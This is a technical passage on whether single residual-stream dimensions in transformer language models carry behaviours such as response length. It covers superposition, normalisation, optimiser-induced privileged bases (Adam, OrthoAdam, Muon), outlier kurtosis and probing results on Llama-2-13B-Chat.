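# Single residual-stream dimensions that carry behaviour in language models

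## Dimensions, directions and what an anchor would be

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Almost all of today's models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer passes the next one a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside these networks, and they want to know where in that vector a property of the model's behaviour is represented, such as the language, tone or length of its answer. The simplest possibility is a single entry, say entry 1,512 out of 4,096, that a person could look up and overwrite. There are good reasons to doubt this, and there is little direct evidence either way. Most of that evidence concerns response length, so length is the running example here.

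### The residual stream as a running sum

The model first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and $d$ stays the same through the whole network. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, $d$ is 512. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, a mid-sized model from Meta, it is 5,120. Each layer then applies two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads a normalised copy of it, computes an update and adds the update back:

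$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

After 20 layers, the vector is the starting vector plus 40 updates, so each entry is a sum of 41 numbers. Whatever an early block writes into entry $i$ stays there, available to every later block, unless a later update cancels it. A single entry could therefore work as a channel running the depth of the network.

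A dimension is one such entry, $x_i$. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, written as a unit vector $u$, and the amount of $x$ along it is $u \cdot x = \sum_i u_i x_i$. Every dimension is also a direction, with weight 1 at entry $i$ and 0 everywhere else. These $d$ directions make up the standard basis, the axes used in the model's weight files. Most directions spread over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so we learn little about any single dimension from finding a model's "length direction".

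An MLP neuron is different from a residual-stream dimension, but the literature often confuses them, partly because "neuron" and "hidden unit" are used for both. The simplest feed-forward block computes $\mathrm{act}(zW_1)W_2$, where $z$ is the normalised vector and $\mathrm{act}$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The neurons are the entries of the middle vector, $\mathrm{act}(zW_1)$. Each neuron reads along one direction of the residual stream and writes along another, and these directions usually involve all $d$ dimensions. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), driving a single MLP neuron at a calibrated strength switched a model's output from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts. But such a neuron moves the stream along a whole direction, so the result doesn't show that any one residual-stream dimension could do the same.

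The normalisation step matters more than it looks. Many current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for an older method:

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

Each dimension has its own learned gain $g_i$, but all of them share one denominator, the RMS of the vector, so editing one dimension also rescales the others. For example, a vector with 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 64 has an RMS of about 1.41. Setting the large entry to zero lowers the RMS to about 1, so every other dimension reaches the next block 41% larger than before. Zeroing a dimension of ordinary size has a negligible effect on the others.

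At the top of the stack, the unembedding matrix $W$ turns the final normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_i W_{t,i}\, g_i\, \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the more likely that token is to come next. A response ends when the model produces an end-of-response token, so its length depends on when that happens. A dimension could influence this directly, through its own term in the sum that gives that token's logit. It could also have a less visible effect much earlier in the network, for example by steering the model towards a list of ten items instead of a one-line reply.

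The last tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects vectors from many prompts, records the property of interest for each (here, the number of tokens in the response) and fits $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$. Good predictions on new prompts show that $x$ contains the information in linear form. To test one dimension, the researcher fits the same kind of model on $x_i$ alone.

### Why one dimension is not expected to mean one thing

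A vector of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can represent more than $d$ concepts by giving each one its own almost-perpendicular direction, an arrangement the paper calls superposition. The concepts then interfere with one another, because an active concept also produces a faint signal along neighbouring directions. If concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active together, and the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.

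The smallest demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition* trains a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When features are absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. If one corner lies on the first axis, the features' first coordinates are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so someone who recorded only the first dimension would see it respond to all five features.

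These were tiny networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. A dimension can also mix features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that features can be orthogonal to each other and still lie at an angle to the axes. Two orthogonal features at 45 degrees to two dimensions don't interfere, yet each dimension mixes both. Features in the residual stream have no obvious reason to line up with the axes, since the choice of axes looks arbitrary in theory.

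Measurements on small models fit this picture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a large set of directions so that any given vector can be rebuilt from a few of them. One learned direction in the residual stream responded almost only to apostrophes, while the single dimension that best tracked apostrophes stood for different things at different ranges of its value. They also had a language model describe each direction and scored how well the description predicted the direction's activity. In samples of 150, learned directions scored higher than individual dimensions, though their advantage over the alternative methods shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer.

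Even MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, although their nonlinearity somewhat favours using each neuron separately. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This weakens the case against using neurons as units of analysis, but it doesn't support using individual residual-stream dimensions that way.

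All of this concerns the typical dimension. An anchor would be an exceptional one, and an average over 150 dimensions can't rule out a single exception among thousands.

### Four claims inside one sentence

"Dimension $i$ carries length" can mean at least four things, and people who say it do not always separate them.

1. Length can be read from $i$: the value of $x_i$ predicts how long the response will be, on prompts that played no part in choosing $i$.
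2. Changing $i$ changes length: overwrite $x_i$ and responses get longer or shorter.
3. The change is specific: responses get longer or shorter while their content, accuracy and fluency stay roughly as they were.
4. The axis does this better than other directions do, whether random ones or ones fitted to length.

From here on, "anchor" means a dimension for which the first three hold. Comparing it with other directions then settles whether the axis itself is special or whether the researcher found an axis because they searched only axes. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) instead uses the word for MLP neurons tied to a named entity, and *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses it for concept directions that the designer fixes during training.

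Dimensions that seem to predict output length are easy to find. If 5,120 dimensions have nothing to do with length, about 51 will still pass a test at the 1% significance level by chance. Confounding is a worse problem because it persists in new data. Essay questions get long answers and sums get short ones, so any dimension that tracks the kind of question will also predict length. The result also depends on what the regression counts as length. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the closest work to a direct study of the question, predicted how many tokens the model had produced so far, not how many it would produce in total. The paper notes that units found by prediction need not take part in controlling length, so it also scaled the units and observed the output.

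Being able to decode a property from a direction does not guarantee control over that property. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), intervening on directions from which a probe could decode empathy shifted empathy scores only partially, if at all. Conversely, a dimension can hold no information about length and still affect it, for instance if the dimension is so large that removing it makes RMSNorm rescale all the others. If ablating a dimension (replacing its value with zero or an average) has no effect, that is weak evidence that the dimension carried no information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that other units may hold the same information, and that the network learned its task with the missing unit in place.

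Length is an awkward example for showing that a dimension has a specific effect, because almost any damage to a model changes how long its answers are. Ablating the empathy direction in a Gemma model shortened responses by about 34 words, though nobody would call it a length direction. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of neurons was enough to cripple a model's language abilities; in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the search identified seven. A model damaged this way may stop immediately or produce nonsense until it reaches the token limit, and either would appear as a large change in response length. A finding about length therefore needs other measurements too, at least of text quality.

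A dimension can look impressive by itself, which makes it easy to skip comparing it with other directions. Suppose a unit-norm probe fitted to length has a weight of 0.3 on dimension $i$. A typical weight in a random unit vector of 4,096 entries is about 0.016, so dimension $i$ stands out by a factor of 19. But it accounts for only 9% of the probe's squared norm, so calling it "the length dimension" would be wrong, even though it is the dimension most involved.

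### The sentiment neuron

The best-known precursor of the idea is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017). At OpenAI, they trained a recurrent network, not a transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. The network had a state of 4,096 units that it updated at each byte, so information moved forward through the text rather than up through a stack of layers.

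They then fitted a linear probe on the 4,096 units, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and found that it relied on very few. A simple threshold on one of these units separated positive from negative reviews in the IMDB set of film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They also had the network write reviews with this unit held at a fixed value. The reviews were favourable at 1 and unfavourable at −1, although some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The evidence for this effect on the writing is a set of printed samples, not a score over many reviews.

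So the sentiment unit meets the criterion for reading, and probably the one for control. Radford and colleagues also suggested that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by retraining the classifier once with the unit removed from its inputs and once with the unit as its only input.

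| Classifier input (accuracy, %) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford set accuracy rises slightly. The information in the unit was also spread across the rest of the network. Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that predicted almost as well, and on the Stanford set 100 randomly chosen units usually predicted better. The single-unit comparison is perhaps more informative, since 100 units have an advantage over one.

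Later accounts tend to overstate what this experiment shows. It removed the unit from the input to a classifier that reads the network, but left the network unchanged. The result shows that the classifier did not need the unit to detect sentiment. The experiment did not test whether the network needs the unit to write a positive review, and neither the 2017 nor the 2019 work measured what else changes when the unit is held fixed.

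OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), predicted that such units would turn out to be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. In the paper itself, Radford and colleagues offered a narrower explanation. A recurrent network of this type has gates, which multiply each unit by a separate number at every step, and they thought that this might encourage concepts to be represented by individual units. A transformer's residual stream has no such gates. The blocks read it through matrices that mix all the dimensions, and the only operation on the stream itself that acts on each dimension separately is the gain in the normalisation step.

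## Why single dimensions stand out at all

The choice of axes is arbitrary in theory, because a trained model's residual stream can be rotated onto any new axes and, if the weights are adjusted to match, the model still computes the same function. Yet in real models a few dimensions hold values many times larger than the rest. Something in training must favour the axes over other directions, and the main suspected cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns each batch of training text into changes to the weights.

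### The rotation argument

Let the row vector $x$, with $d$ entries, be the residual stream at one token position. Let $R$ be a $d \times d$ matrix with $RR^\top = R^\top R = I$, so $R$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. We want to replace $x$ with $xR^\top$ everywhere and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. We assume for now that the normalisation step has no gains.

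1. The embedding matrix writes the first vector for each token. Multiply it on the right by $R^\top$, and the stream starts out as $xR^\top$.
2. Rotation preserves length, so $\mathrm{RMS}(xR^\top) = \mathrm{RMS}(x)$, and the normalised vector $z$ becomes $zR^\top$.
3. The first MLP matrix, $W_1$, reads the stream. Replace it with $RW_1$. Then $(zR^\top)(RW_1) = zW_1$, so every MLP neuron receives the same input as before and gives the same output.
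4. The second MLP matrix, $W_2$, writes to the stream. Replace it with $W_2R^\top$. An update $u$ becomes $uR^\top$, and the sum is $xR^\top + uR^\top = (x+u)R^\top$, the old stream in rotated form.
5. Attention works the same way. Its query, key and value matrices read, so they get $R$ in front, and its output matrix writes, so it gets $R^\top$ behind.
6. The unembedding reads the last vector and gets $R$ in front. The rotations cancel and the logits are unchanged.

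Step 2 fails if each dimension has its own gain. Let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of gains, so that a block's input is $zG$. After the rotation the input would be $zR^\top G$, but step 2 holds only if it is $zGR^\top$, and these differ unless all the gains are equal. For example, if $z = (1, 1)$ and the gains are 2 and 1, applying the gains and then rotating by 90 degrees gives $(-1, 2)$, while rotating first gives $(-2, 1)$.

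The fix is to absorb the gains into the weights first. Since $(zG)W_1 = z(GW_1)$, multiplying row $i$ of every matrix that reads this normalised vector by $g_i$ lets us set all the gains to 1 without changing the model's output. We can then rotate the stream, again without changing the output, and the new reading matrix is $RGW_1$. (LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries, a linear operation that the writing matrices can absorb.) *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists per-dimension gains among the things that can't absorb a rotation. Absorbing them into the weights solves this in a finished model, but during training they are separate parameters and could still favour the axes.

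Chip designers already use rotations of the residual stream to make low-precision arithmetic more accurate. Shashank (2026), in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)*, ran T5-small, a 60-million-parameter translation model, in 8-bit arithmetic. A few residual-stream dimensions had values so large that a number format with enough range to hold them left almost no precision for the others. Folding a rotation into the weights beforehand spread the large values over all the dimensions and improved the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly 11 decibels at every layer, without changing the function the model computes in exact arithmetic.

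If one dimension carries response length in some model, there is another model with different weights that produces exactly the same text but represents length along a direction spread over thousands of dimensions. Behavioural tests alone could not tell the two models apart. Whether a single dimension carries length therefore depends on the model's particular weights, and if one does, the explanation has to come from how training produced those weights.

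### Testing for a preferred basis

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, Anthropic, 2023) examines why, as Tim Dettmers had reported, certain dimensions in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ dimensions, which is under 3% when there are 1,280 dimensions.

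They looked for the same effect in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual-stream dimensions. Following Dettmers, they called any entry with an absolute value above 6 an outlier. For each layer, they counted the dimensions that had at least one outlier in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The number grew with depth, and a typical layer had 20–60 such dimensions, or roughly 2–5% of the total. The criterion is lenient, because a single extreme value among 131,072 tokens qualifies a dimension.

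A threshold of 6 is also arbitrary, so they wanted a measure without one. They used the kurtosis of the entries of a single vector:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i$$

The fourth power makes $\kappa$ very sensitive to a few extreme entries. If the axes have no special role, $\kappa$ should be about 3. In that case, each feature points in a random direction, and the entries of a random direction behave like independent draws from a Gaussian (a bell curve). Scaling Gaussian values and adding them gives Gaussian values again, so the whole vector should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues computed $\kappa$ for many tokens and averaged the results.

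The measured kurtosis was far above 3. Applying a fixed random rotation to the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the original axes. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features could have Gaussian activations.

Kurtosis also doesn't measure how many dimensions stand out. A set of 4,095 Gaussian entries with a variance of 1 has a kurtosis of about 3, but adding a single entry of 64 raises it to about 1,000.

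### Normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues tested whether normalisation causes the effect, since LayerNorm has a separate gain for each dimension. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned gain shared by all dimensions, so the operation is the same in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its kurtosis was similar or slightly higher.

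The second candidate was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that training might therefore keep features of different sizes on different dimensions. With the shared gain, the model should have been fully rotatable, so Elhage and colleagues applied the rotation described above to the trained weights. On average, the increase in loss (the model's prediction error) was tiny compared with the baseline of 3.02 and much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, so rounding in the forward pass was not the reason.

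Rounding could still matter for the gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight. To test this, the researchers trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. The "shared rotation" model applied the same rotation at every read from the stream and its transpose at every write, so all blocks computed in one basis while the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two blocks shared a basis.

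Both models ended up with essentially the same loss as the baseline, after small differences early in training. In both, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the shared-rotation model's vectors into the basis where the blocks computed, the heavy tails returned, about as strong as in the baseline. In the independent-rotations model, only small tails appeared, mostly in early layers. A single block seems to have a slight effect, which becomes large when all the blocks work on the same axes.

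The models in these runs learned just as well without a privileged basis in the residual stream, so next-token prediction doesn't require information to align with single dimensions. Elhage and colleagues regarded this alignment as a side effect of training.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, was the only candidate left on their list. It rescales the update for each weight separately. They reached it by elimination and named it as the most likely cause, but said they could not be certain because an unidentified mechanism might be responsible. They left the follow-up experiments to others.

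### How Adam depends on the axes

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient. For each weight $w_i$ with gradient $g_i$ (not the normalisation gain here), Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta_1 m_i + (1-\beta_1)g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta_2 v_i + (1-\beta_2)g_i^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

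Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i}$ makes the steps relatively large for weights with small gradients.

Suppose there are two weights and the first gradient is $(3, 4)$. SGD moves the weights in the ratio 3:4, while Adam divides each component by its own size and so moves both equally. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$ and both optimisers move along that axis, which is the ratio 3:4 in the old coordinates. Rotating the axes therefore changed Adam's step but not SGD's.

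*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves in general that rotating the parameter space rotates SGD's path with it, while Adam's path is only guaranteed to follow when the change reorders the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) extends this to signed permutations, which reorder the axes and flip some of their signs. Adam squares each entry of the gradient $x$, which removes the signs, and reordering the entries before or after squaring gives the same result. For a general rotation $Q$, squaring the entries of $Qx$ gives a different result from squaring the entries of $x$ and then applying $Q$.

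Singh tested this on pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but one copy had its query and key weights rotated inside each attention head. After a single Adam step on identical data, the two copies' logits differed by four orders of magnitude more than rounding-sized noise could explain. The copies did not diverge this way under SGD, or under a version of Adam that uses one shared average of squared gradients for all weights. Because the rotations were inside the heads and not on the residual stream, the result confirms the property of Adam but does not show that it causes outlier dimensions.

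Given the permutation result, an anchor's index in one training run does not predict its index in a run with a different seed, because standard random initialisation and Adam work the same way for every dimension. If length ended up on dimension 1,512 in the first run, it would be no more likely to end up there in the second than on any other dimension.

Adam even benefits from the standard axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in a randomly rotated version of the whole parameter space of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, and training slowed by 16%. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues trained normally, but their rotations mixed only the stream side of each matrix. For matrices that read the stream, the closest equivalent that Maes and colleagues tested mixes the weights leading into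 the same neuron, and this did no harm. For matrices that write to the stream, the closest equivalent mixes the weights leaving the same neuron, and this slowed training somewhat, so the two sets of results do not agree perfectly.

### Changing the optimiser

Caples and Neuhaus ran the experiment missing from the 2023 work. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong forum post, they trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum (a running average of past gradients). They report excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), which is 0 for an arbitrary basis. It rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

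The paper describes Adam as "conclusively" the cause. The contrast between the Adam and SGD models is very large, and both had the same loss, so poorer learning can't explain it. But the result comes from one small architecture trained on one simple dataset, and SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of the axes. A cleaner test keeps Adam and changes only the basis in which it works.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, did this with an optimiser they call OrthoAdam. It applies a fixed random rotation to each parameter's gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They also tested replacing softmax, the function that makes each attention head's weights over earlier tokens add up to 1, with "softmax-1", which lets the total fall below 1. With ordinary softmax, when no earlier token is useful to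 a head, the head tends to put its weight on the first token. The table shows part of their comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Normalisation gain | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | shared | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average of gradients) | shared | softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
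| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | shared | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | shared | softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| Adam | one per dimension | softmax-1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | one per dimension | softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The first five rows are the best evidence that Adam causes the outliers. Rotating the basis Adam works in reduces the kurtosis from 140 to 3 at almost the same perplexity. But the last three rows show that when RMSNorm has one gain per dimension, as in Llama models, the outliers persist under OrthoAdam and are larger than under Adam. So the optimiser isn't the only thing that can make individual dimensions stand out. Normalisation can be enough to sustain the outliers, although Elhage and colleagues had ruled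 it out as their source in the Adam-trained model they studied.

Outliers also return with ordinary softmax. In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis separately at the first token. For GPT-2 with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, it was 446 at the first token but only 20 at the others, so most of the remaining outlier effect was at the first token. For a Llama-2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis even at the other tokens (170.0 with Adam, 169.5 with OrthoAdam), but adding softmax-1 lowered it to 6.9. The first-token outlier also persists in other designs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models a separate protected channel for their answer, and an outlier formed on a fixed dimension inside that channel.

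Changing the architecture can also prevent outliers, even with Adam. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) built a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with AdamW, the common variant of Adam. Kurtosis exceeded 600 with standard blocks and stayed under 10 with theirs, at a similar loss. (They average over tokens before computing kurtosis, so its minimum is 1 and their numbers aren't comparable with those in the table.) In a 125-million-parameter model with standard blocks, replacing AdamW with SOAP, which runs AdamW in a rotated basis derived from the gradients, lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity. That model had ordinary LayerNorm with a gain for every dimension, the kind of setting in which OrthoAdam had failed. Nobody has explained the difference,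 though SOAP adapts its rotation during training and OrthoAdam uses a random one.

He et al. attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers, such as Adam, that rescale each weight's update separately. This explanation fits the results better than Adam alone does. The exact mechanism is still unclear, but smaller learning rates reduced the outliers, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's rescaling.

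### Recent models without Adam

For years this was mostly of theoretical interest, because almost everyone trained language models with Adam or AdamW. That has started to change with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of the gradient for a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, so the update has the same strength in every direction it covers. Singh proves that rotating the weights rotates the resulting update in the same way, as it does with SGD.

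*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest pretraining run designed to avoid outliers. Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models, with 2% training overhead. So a model of useful size can learn from a realistic amount of text without its activations visibly concentrating in individual dimensions. However, they made three changes together: Muon, a normalisation step with a single gain, and a learned projection for the embeddings. Their comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, though Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that the single gain may matter a lot.

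*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon. These large models were not designed to avoid outliers. In the standard recipe, AdamW still trains the embedding, the output matrix and scalar parameters, so its updates act along the residual stream's axes at the model's input and output. These models may therefore have a privileged basis, and measurements are needed to find out.

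Switching to Muon only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, seems to have little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. One would expect this if pretraining had already determined which dimensions stand out, since an optimiser that treats all directions alike would not particularly tend to undo the alignment.

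### Do two models share their axes?

Kurtosis only detects extreme values, and an axis could be special without having any. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) therefore compares pairs of Pythia models that have the same size but different random seeds and data order. It scores how well the individual dimensions of one model match those of the other, then repeats the comparison after a random rotation. The difference between the two scores is the basis privilege. Before training, basis privilege averaged 0.003 across five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which was not significantly different from zero. It grew most after roughly 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and was still rising at the last checkpoint.

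Like the optimiser experiments, this supports the view that the preference for axes is learned. A match between separately trained models also suggests that some dimensions respond to similar things in both, whatever their size.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) appears to find the opposite, but its two main statistics barely distinguish a random rotation from a random reshuffling of the axes. The paper fits the rotation that best maps one Pythia-70M model's residual stream onto another's, and concludes that this rotation looks uniformly random. Its distance from the identity matrix is within 0.1% of $\sqrt{2d}$, the value for a random rotation. A reshuffling would give practically the same distance, because each axis that moves adds 2 to the squared distance, and moving nearly all 512 axes gives about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The eigenvalues of a random reshuffling are also spread almost evenly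 around the unit circle, like those of a random rotation. Two models could therefore share many of their axes in a different order and still produce both results. Adam's updates don't depend on how the axes are ordered, so we should expect the order to differ between models.

### A large value is not a concept

In models trained with Adam, a concept's direction is more likely to fall almost exactly on a single dimension than it would be if training favoured no axis. Without that preference, it would do so about as often as a random direction, which is practically never in a space of thousands of dimensions. It is therefore reasonable to search the dimensions one by one, provided that researchers also try rotated axes for comparison.

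But neither the kurtosis test nor the optimiser experiments use concept labels, so they can't show whether a dimension tracks a concept. Suppose dimension 7 equals 64 at every token. It would push the kurtosis to about 1,000 but couldn't predict response length, because it never varies. If dimension 8 were +1 before long responses and −1 before short ones, it would predict length perfectly, yet it would rank below dimension 7 by size and leave the kurtosis near 3, because ±1 is an ordinary value.

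Real outliers look more like dimension 7. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same dimensions are extreme whatever the input text, and suggested that these dimensions are artefacts of the optimiser that match no meaningful feature of the input. They didn't test this, and a dimension that is always large can still vary around its average, or serve a general function that the whole network depends on. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders do align with outlier dimensions, but their post gives no data for it.

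## Finding a length dimension from activations

If a dimension carries length, its values should differ between short and long responses, so the obvious way to find one is to record a model's vectors while it writes and test every entry. Moon and colleagues did nearly this with Llama-2-13B-Chat. They found a few entries that were far more informative than the rest, and multiplying them by large factors made the model's summaries longer or shorter. But this is limited evidence about a length dimension, because the search looked for entries that predict how many tokens the model has already written, and the edits changed only one block's contribution to a dimension, not its whole value.

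### The task and the prompts

Each input was a sentence from a Google dataset, and the model had to shorten it by dropping the less important words. In the test set, the reference summaries are on average 45% as long as the source. Moon and colleagues used three prompts:

- **No-constraint** asks for the sentence without its less important tokens.
- **Length** also gives the number of tokens to delete.
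- **Priming** gives the length of the source, the number of tokens to delete and the number to keep.

The numbers in the last two prompts come from the reference summary and specify how long the answer should be. Decoding always took the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison.

### Predicting the generation step

For every token of a summary, they saved four vectors in each layer: the output of the attention block, the residual stream after that output is added, the output of the feed-forward block, and the stream after that addition. The label for each vector was its generation step $n$, which is 1 at the first token of the summary, 2 at the second, and so on. A small network with 100 hidden neurons then learned to predict $n$ from the vector. Its score is

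$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (n - \hat{n})^2}{\sum (n - \bar{n})^2},$$

where $\hat n$ is the prediction and $\bar n$ the average step. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. These are the scores for Llama-2-13B-Chat in 4-bit precision with the No-constraint prompt:

| Vector | First layer | Second layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
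| Stream after attention | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Stream after feed-forward | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The second layer's attention output had the highest score, or close to it, in nearly all the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 models tested. Higher numerical precision made little difference. Moon and colleagues conclude that models represent length early, mainly through attention, though in this model the second layer scored only 0.01 higher than the first.

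The stream must hold information about the step at that point, despite the score of 0.08. At each position, the feed-forward block reads only a normalised copy of the stream, and the step can be predicted from the block's output with an $R^2$ of 0.90. A block can't add information that its input lacks, so the small network must have failed to extract what was there. Low scores for single entries likewise don't prove that the information is absent.

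A more basic limitation of the high scores is that the step is still almost perfectly predictable with the No-constraint prompt, which gives the model no target length. We would expect this if the vectors simply encode how far the model has got.

### The best single units

Next, they trained a separate network on each of the 5,120 entries (which they call "hidden units") of the second layer's attention output. The table shows the five best units for each prompt, with $R^2$ in brackets, before and after they fine-tuned the model on the summarisation data.

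| Model and prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average of top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, No-constraint | 2,100 (0.11) | 110 (0.10) | 435 (0.09) | 3,499 (0.07) | 190 (0.07) | 0.06 |
| Original, Length | 2,100 (0.14) | 110 (0.10) | 435 (0.06) | 321 (0.05) | 1,411 (0.05) | 0.05 |
| Original, Priming | 371 (0.38) | 2,741 (0.32) | 1,380 (0.23) | 4,698 (0.19) | 4,554 (0.18) | 0.08 |
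| Fine-tuned, No-constraint | 2,741 (0.42) | 1,380 (0.35) | 371 (0.34) | 4,698 (0.28) | 2,282 (0.26) | 0.19 |
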